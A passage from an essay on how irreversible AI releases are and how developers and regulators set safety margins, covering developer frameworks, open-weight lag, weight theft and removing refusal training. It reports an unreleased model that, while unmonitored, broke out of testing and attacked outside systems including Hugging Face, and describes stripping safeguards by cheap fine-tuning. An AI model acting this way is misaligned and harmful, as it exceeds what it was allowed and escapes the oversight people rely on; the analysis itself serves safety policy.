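| Internal use | Staff access and running agents | Seconds to hours | Code and decisions already in use |
| Hosted access | All use through the provider | Hours to about a day | Answers that users have saved or acted on |
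| Published finding | Nothing, once people have read it | Only a delay before publication helps | The knowledge |
| Stolen weights | Further theft | Unknown, as the owner may not notice | At least one copy in the wrong hands |
| Public weights | The official download | Minutes | Every copy, and every model made from one |

The middle of this order is debatable. Police might recover a stolen model by catching the thief while there is only one stolen copy, but nobody can make readers forget a paper. Those readers still need skill and computing power to use what they learned, though, whereas the thief has a finished model.

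### Training, internal use and hosted access

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. It also halts the output if it breaks down, so a breakdown causes a false alarm rather than a miss.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time taken to notice the problem and make that decision, which could be far longer. Thirty-five seconds is very fast for a company, but an agent connected to a network could delete a database in less time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore combines monitoring with sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach during research.

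ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that AI models under test reached outside systems in July 2026 and that OpenAI later paused some of its training. Developers can usually resume a paused run from the last saved version, so they lose mainly time and money, though those losses can be large. OpenAI says that stricter security in its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

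A company can withdraw a model from its own staff just as quickly, but it then has to check the work the model did. If a faulty model has been writing code for three months, the code remains after the model is switched off.

Hosted models take a little longer to withdraw because so many people use them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users got the old model back without doing anything, but OpenAI could not undo what they had done on the new one's advice. The US government also relied on a developer's control over its hosted models when it ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

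Developers can learn from reversible steps before they take a permanent one. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with its model GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This applies the option value argument, but developers can't learn from hosted use what people will do with copies they have modified.

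### Published findings

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Google could not have undone this by withdrawing the paper a year later, because other companies were already building on it.

The time to control a finding is before it is published. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Once most users have installed the fix, the finding is of little use to an attacker. But there is no fix for a finding such as a cheaper way to train a powerful model, which stays useful to everyone who learns it.

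### Why public weights persist

Access to AI models ranges from internal use only to free download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. After that, the developer controls only its own copy, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2.

Copies also change as they spread. People train a model further, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines or build it into an agent, and upload the result for others to modify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a safety evaluation covers only the original, and nobody has to evaluate the versions that follow. By July 2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

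Most people who download a model could not remove its safeguards themselves, but Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can do so and publish the result for everyone else. Repairs spread less reliably, because a fix for an open-weight model works only where people choose to install it, whereas a host can fix a flaw for all its users at once.

Licences do little to control how released models are used. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence terms prohibited. Developers can try to hide an identifying mark in a model to trace its descendants. Such marks are harder to preserve when users can alter the weights, and a mark that survives only identifies the copy and does not stop its use.

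The same persistence also makes open weights attractive. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists among their benefits that a provider can't change or withdraw a model people depend on. A hospital that builds a service on open weights can keep it running for as long as it likes.

### How long safeguards last

Developers of hosted models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, monitoring and rules about who may use them. A copy of the weights includes only the refusal training, because the other protections run on the provider's computers.

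Further training can remove those refusals. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and others in which ordinary customisation accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. For less than $200 of computing, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, in a version with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). The largest current models are much bigger and cost more to modify, which limits how many people can do it, though that limit matters less if one of them publishes the modified model.

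Some developers try to make safeguards durable by training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. So far, these methods have tended to hide the knowledge more than erase it, and modest further training has brought it back. Tse and colleagues also warn that durability tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but its refusals barely hindered the tests.

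A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that the safeguards will fail. This matters most for large models, because the gap between what a model can do with and without safeguards grows with its size. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the remaining risk are also less certain for an open release. In the margin formula, publishing the weights increases both the measurement error and the harm from a miss.

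### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more durable approach is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material at all. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

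The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted this training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly as much text as 2,000 long books. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training, with no loss of unrelated abilities.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool. The models in the experiment had less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest open-weight models, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed. Tse and colleagues also say that researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities. They recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several.

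Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has tried something similar on a leading model. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the model's failure rate, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the model's predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

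Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because a model can learn much of it from ordinary programming, which developers want to keep, while the knowledge needed for a biological weapon includes more specialised facts. The two results are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtering survived further training, and Moonshot's scores are for the model before anyone has tried to restore what it lost.

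### Weights and capabilities

Even if every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro disappeared, other developers could still train models with the same abilities. Many different sets of weights can provide the same capability, so deleting one set removes the capability only if nobody else has it or can reproduce it.

The benefit of withholding weights therefore depends on which models others have. If no other model has the capability, withholding the weights keeps it scarce until another developer catches up. If several closed models have it, it stays scarce only until one of their owners, or a new competitor, releases the weights of an equivalent model. If people can already download an equivalent, withholding another achieves very little.

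OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in August 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other open-weight models of the time did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

Developers who compare each release only with what is already available can miss small increases that add up. If five releases in a row each raise the best available ability by 5 percent, none adds much, but together they raise it by 28 percent. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also periodically review the cumulative trend.

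### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Their estimates range from about two to seven months.

| Ability | Source | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla, September 2026 | Fitted trend | About 4.4 months |
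| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as a given open-weight model to when that open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

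The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that measure, closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do. The length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because a single strong closed model could widen the gap again.

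For hacking, AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks that test particular skills and almost seven months on long simulated attacks, although it had fewer of the long attacks and considers them weaker evidence. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

In April 2026, a few months before AISI published these results, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made unusually large advances in hacking. AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would soon match them. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly had, scoring 160 on a hacking index compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and the lag estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*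 predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. If a company needs six months to replace its vulnerable software, it would finish in time with a lag of six to ten months, but a four-month lag would leave it exposed for two months.

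Defenders get the whole lag only if they start on the first day. They may get more if a developer gives them early access, since developers often have a model for some time before releasing it. They get less if they learn about an ability only when criminals begin to use it. The lag also depends on what competitors choose to build and publish, so a plan that needs all of it has no margin.

### Theft and copying

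A developer that decides never to publish its weights can still lose control of them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama models. About a week later somebody posted them on an online forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights continued to circulate. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

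Both leaks came through people who had been trusted with the files. The same could happen under schemes that offer downloads only to approved users, which Tse and colleagues suggest as a compromise between hosted access and full release. If 1,000 approved users each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent.

A thief who keeps the weights secret spreads a capability less than a public release would. But the thief may be a government or criminal group with a particular use in mind, and the owner may not know about the theft. If so, defenders lose time to prepare without realising it.

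Theft can also be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 2.2 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying would take about 93 days, giving security staff far more time to notice the theft. Anthropic announced controls on outgoing traffic in May 2025. Like a narrow vessel in a uranium plant, such a limit works before anyone has noticed a problem, although it won't stop an employee who carries out a disk.

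RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the best-known assessment of laboratory security. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues concluded that protection against such states would take much more investment over several years. Laboratories have since tightened their security, as OpenAI's complaint about costs and delays suggests, but we lack public evidence that any of them could keep out a determined major state. Developers should probably plan for possible theft whenever they train a model whose release would be unacceptable.

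Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without having its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which developers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A host can close such accounts, but it can't retrieve the answers. The copy is usually imperfect but may shorten the lag. Ending hosted access therefore withdraws the model but only partly reverses the spread of its capabilities.

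### Containing harm without recalling the weights

People may be able to prevent much of the harm from a released model even though they can't recall it. Tse and colleagues include society's ability to withstand and recover from harm in their test for release. A model crosses their threshold when the danger it adds outpaces society's defences, so a release that is too risky this year might be acceptable in three years if those defences improve.

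This argument is strongest for hacking. If people repair the flaws that a model can exploit in the software of 2026, the model will lose much of its power to do harm by 2030, even though its weights will still exist. Defenders can also run open-weight models on their own computers to look for flaws, without sending sensitive code to another company.

Zhang doubts that defenders will benefit as much as attackers. Defenders have to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders of critical systems also hesitate to rely on AI tools that still make mistakes. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Many organisations also run old software for years after a fix is available. AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing a highly capable hacking model "persistent and irreversible".

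The cost of running a large model offers some protection against misuse, but less than it might seem. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models need expensive hardware. Yet at the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. Those prices are for models running on a host's computers, and the host may notice the misuse and stop it. People who want to avoid that oversight have to pay for their own hardware.

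Biological defences are harder to improve quickly, because the human body can't be updated overnight like software. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for anything dangerous, and this works whichever AI model the customer has used. But if the checks fail and an outbreak kills people, that harm can't be undone.

*Beyond the Binary* noted in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Models then were much weaker than today's, so their record is weak evidence about future models.

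Defences also have to be ready before open-weight models acquire a dangerous ability. AISI measured how far these models trail closed ones only in hacking. If they also trail by four to seven months in biology, a government that needs two years to make DNA checks compulsory would have to begin 17 to 20 months before the first closed model acquired the dangerous ability.

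## How AI developers and regulators place triggers for irreversible steps

Most leading AI developers have published rules for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, most of these rules set a timetable for testing and conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready. The rules are much less specific about the margin. Of those discussed here, only a framework for open-weight models places its triggers earlier expressly because developers can't undo a release.

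### OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is net new if people could not already cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or if the harm is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

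As in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the "or" means that a harm has to meet only one of the two conditions. A cyberattack that did enough damage in an afternoon would qualify even if engineers could repair everything within a month, and so would a slow harm that nobody could reverse. A slow, reversible harm would not. The criterion is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, because people can't respond in time to a sudden harm or undo an irremediable one afterwards.

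OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category on the grounds that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities is a "potentially irremediable risk". But OpenAI uses irremediability only to decide which risks get a trigger. It doesn't set the trigger further from the danger when the harm is irremediable.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. A model with High capability makes existing threats considerably worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must secure such a model during development and have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen. It needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

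A model reaching the High threshold is therefore some warning that it may approach the Critical one. OpenAI says this explicitly for self-improvement, and expects to have made significant progress on security and safety research by the time a model reaches High. It gives no figure for the distance between the two levels.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met in either of two ways, one much later than the other. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than humans at research. The lagging indicator is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations before it met the lagging indicator and had to stop. Bank supervisors had the same problem in 2008, when reported capital fell only after the loans had gone bad.

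The rules can also loosen. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. If a competitor published dangerous model weights, nobody could withdraw them, so OpenAI's reason to adjust could be permanent.

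In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller harms than the older Preparedness Framework does, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also covers the manipulation of public opinion, which may be neither sudden nor permanent. The Preparedness Framework's criterion still matters, because OpenAI (2026) says that framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

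The 2026 document promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives an example: when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. OpenAI also treats the result of any one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Both practices allow for measurement error, but OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be to rule out a capability, which would determine z.

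### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" rule to a forthcoming model, Astra, on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

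OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones, and Astra discovered and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI took 25 days to move from suspicion to a firm conclusion. If its rule had required proof, it would have had no duty to act during that time.

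OpenAI's response after crossing the threshold is harder to assess. It had paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, then released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The 2025 framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company could end the halt by writing a standard and deciding that it had met that standard.

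OpenAI had evidence for that decision. In its tests of attempts to get around Astra's hacking safeguards, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters, account restrictions and monitoring to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. The same test results would be a weak argument for publishing Astra's weights, because outsiders could remove the refusals, and the other safeguards work only when OpenAI hosts the model.

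A safeguard that starts only when developers believe a model is dangerous also has a weakness, because it gives no protection when they underestimate the model. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked outside systems during a test, breaking into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

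*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are now expected to pause the work. A model could therefore run for up to an hour after detection. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

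In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Similarly, analysts at a nuclear plant must show that a process will stay below critical before anyone starts it. OpenAI describes full safety cases, meaning complete evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable, as an aspiration. By November OpenAI was organising its safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to external release, which is roughly the order in which its decisions become harder to reverse.

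### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic published an unusually precise margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

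Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level in one test. By the next test it has four times the effective compute it had at the first, and it could become dangerous at six times. The developer then has to respond before effective compute grows by another factor of 1.5. If the training run uses computing power at a steady rate and reaches the second test after 80 days, it could reach the dangerous level 40 days later. Most of the sixfold buffer covers the interval between tests, and the rest has to cover both the response time and any error in the tests.

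Anthropic found this buffer hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's version history that one set of tests was never explicitly designed to establish the factor of six. With its techniques, the company could not confidently predict what a model would do with six times the compute, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

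Some of the tests also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. They resemble the persistent overestimates of the northern cod stock, for which a larger z is a poor remedy.

Another round of Anthropic's tests finished three days late, partly because staff were improving the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Better tests reduce measurement error, but testing half as often doubles the time in which a model can improve unnoticed. The change made the policy safer only if the first effect was larger, and Anthropic did not publish a calculation comparing the two.

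The policy had separate standards for deployment and security, so it recognised that stolen weights need their own protection. But it did not widen the margin for theft to account for its permanence. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to withstand. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that month. Both the Llama and Mistral leaks had come from people with authorised access, although neither seems to have needed much sophistication.

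By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise made one requirement apply before a model crossed the threshold, because the measurements had become less reliable.

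### From a promise to pause to risk reports

The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of protections Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and a list of stronger protections it recommends for the whole industry.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons, beginning with what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

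Anthropic had adopted the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result was too weak to persuade them. Government action had been slow, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

The last reason is that the policy's higher levels might have required securing model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that this is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have kept its promise by defining those levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

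Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. They describe what its models can do, how the models might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. A separate roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the procedure for updating risk reports between scheduled dates.

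Critics objected that allowing a company to pause is very different from requiring it to. Chris Painter of METR warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Regular reports suit harms that people can still correct after reading about them, but they are much less suited to the theft of model weights, because reporting a theft later doesn't recover the weights.

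Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone is that less careful developers would then set the pace of AI development. This is reasonable for capabilities, since other companies will probably reach them within months, but weaker for theft. Until competitors catch up, a thief who steals the best model gets something nobody else could have supplied, so the leading developer adds the most risk by storing weights it can't protect.

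### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind tied its margin to its testing schedule. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 defined critical capability levels, at which a model without further protection could cause severe harm. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. An "early warning" test would flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

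This covers the interval between tests, the part of the margin that the ICES formula for fish leaves out. But if the flag covers only that interval, it leaves no time to respond. A company that needs four months to improve its security would have to set the flag four months earlier.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also treated weight security separately from deployment. It based the level of security on what a thief could do with the weights, recommending tighter security for models that could greatly accelerate AI research than for models that could help with hacking or weapons. Tighter security makes theft less likely, but it does not give the company an earlier warning.

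OpenAI took some of its criteria, including "instantaneous or irremediable", from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. Meta's framework mattered more for release decisions, because Meta was then publishing the weights of its leading models. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, even if the model could not make the attack possible. If a model would make such an attack possible and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

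Meta's trigger for withholding a model therefore left a margin below the level at which the model could enable a catastrophe, although Meta didn't quantify that margin and applied the same rule to every kind of release. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its later framework that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. A developer that can't monitor a model after release has to build its whole margin into the decision to release it.

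### Earlier triggers for open weights

The most direct connection between permanence and the margin is in a framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. They argue that triggers for open-weight models need to be "set more conservatively". The framework takes its basic terms from an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, in which a "red line" is an unacceptable outcome, corresponding to a limit, and a "yellow line" is an early warning, corresponding to a trigger.

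They argue that when people use a model without a host's controls, the same capability is more likely to lead to harm that nobody stops.

Publishing a model's weights also widens the range of possible attackers. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A host can admit some of these groups and exclude others, but all four can obtain published weights.

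Open release means fewer controls and more attackers, so society's defences have to deal with more danger. It raises the chance of harm at any given level of capability, so under the cost rule the developer has to act at a lower level.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies with their safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows their effects |
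| Yellow | Tolerable only if developers and hosting sites reduce it | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers hosted access while it evaluates a weight release |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model |

Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone. A host can run a yellow-zone model behind identity checks and filters, but those protections disappear when the weights become public. In practice, a model in the yellow zone when hosted has to reach the green zone before its developer publishes it in full. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot suspend it, and only society's wider defences can limit the harm.

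Tse and colleagues also tell developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model. A company that has safely hosted a model for six months would therefore need new evidence before publishing its weights. Of these rules, this is the clearest example of a trigger based on irreversibility itself.

The framework's working example is Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, in which the weights came last. At each earlier stage, Z.ai could still have decided to keep the weights private. But the account describes only evaluations that Z.ai completed and doesn't include any result that would have led the company to withhold the weights. Z.ai staff also helped write the framework, so the example is useful as a procedure but is weak evidence that the procedure can lead a developer to withhold weights.

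Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. This could undo some of the framework's caution, because the best closed models keep improving. A given level of hacking ability could drop from the most intensive checks to the lightest within a year or two while remaining just as dangerous. The comparison also leaves out the safeguards that a closed model's host applies. An open model that only matches a closed one may still be the first version that criminals can use freely. Tse and colleagues accept that comparison with existing models doesn't settle how much harm a release could cause, so a developer should use it alongside a fixed limit.

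The framework gives no number for how much earlier its triggers should be. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead, and say that the threshold may later rise if the open-source community becomes good at finding threats. Starting with a low threshold and raising it later is right when releasing weights is permanent, because a developer can still publish withheld weights after defences improve.

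### Safety margins and approval in law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and include a safety margin when they compare a model with those levels. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that underestimate it, and for safeguards that people circumvent or disable.

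These are sensible things to allow for, and they correspond fairly closely to the rate of change and measurement error in the fisheries margin. The Code lets each company decide how large its margin should be. The phrase "appropriate safety margins" in OpenAI's 2026 framework closely follows the Code's wording and is no more specific.

The Code considers reversibility earlier, when companies identify systemic risks, the kind it covers. One characteristic that helps identify such a risk is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. As with OpenAI's criterion, irreversibility helps decide which risks get attention but has no stated effect on the margin. A careful company would still set a wider margin for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can disable its safeguards, but a less careful company could meet the Code's written requirements with the same margin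 for open and closed models.

US states have mostly required disclosure. Large developers in California and New York must publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This lets outsiders see when a framework lacks a safety margin, but publication doesn't add one. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules based on capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce commitments such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

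By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also create a federal regulator and set up evaluations.

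Developers can usually release a model unless a regulator blocks it, so the model goes out if the regulator is slow or uncertain. If the law requires approval first, the developer must wait until the regulator decides. The difference is modest for hosted models, because the government can still order a shutdown after release, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For open weights, a later order would affect only the official download, not existing copies. Compulsory approval is therefore easiest to justify for open weights, and a law could reasonably require it for them while relying on later intervention for hosted models.

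### Waiting periods

A developer can also set a margin as a waiting period. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). He described this as an experiment, and also proposed a legal requirement to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

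Using a model for research after the waiting period is only partly reversible. A company can stop within hours, but its researchers will still know what the model discovered, and the next model may already incorporate the results. Staff can use the waiting period to look for sabotage, deception or unexpected abilities.

One advantage of a waiting period over a capability threshold is that it starts whenever a new frontier model exists, whether or not anyone has recognised that the model is dangerous. OpenAI failed to catch its unmonitored model because it had misjudged the model's ability. A wait that applied to every new model would not have depended on that judgement.

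The wait is useful only if people can learn enough in that time to change the decision. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting to concluding that Astra had reached the Critical level. A 14-day wait would have ended before that conclusion, while a 60-day wait would have left five weeks to act on it. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology suggests that even 90 days is too short for some questions. A fixed period also shouldn't expire while an important test is still running. If staff may start using the model on day 15 without an answer, the rule has the same weakness as a power to block.

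How much the wait slows research depends on how often new models arrive. If a company builds one every six months and the wait delays all of its research, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 8 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 33 to 49 percent. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

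## A worked margin for releasing model weights, and the case against wide margins

Tse and colleagues advise lower triggers for open-weight models, and the margin formula from fisheries can turn that advice into a number, given the necessary inputs. The inputs here are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of them for AI.

### An illustrative calculation

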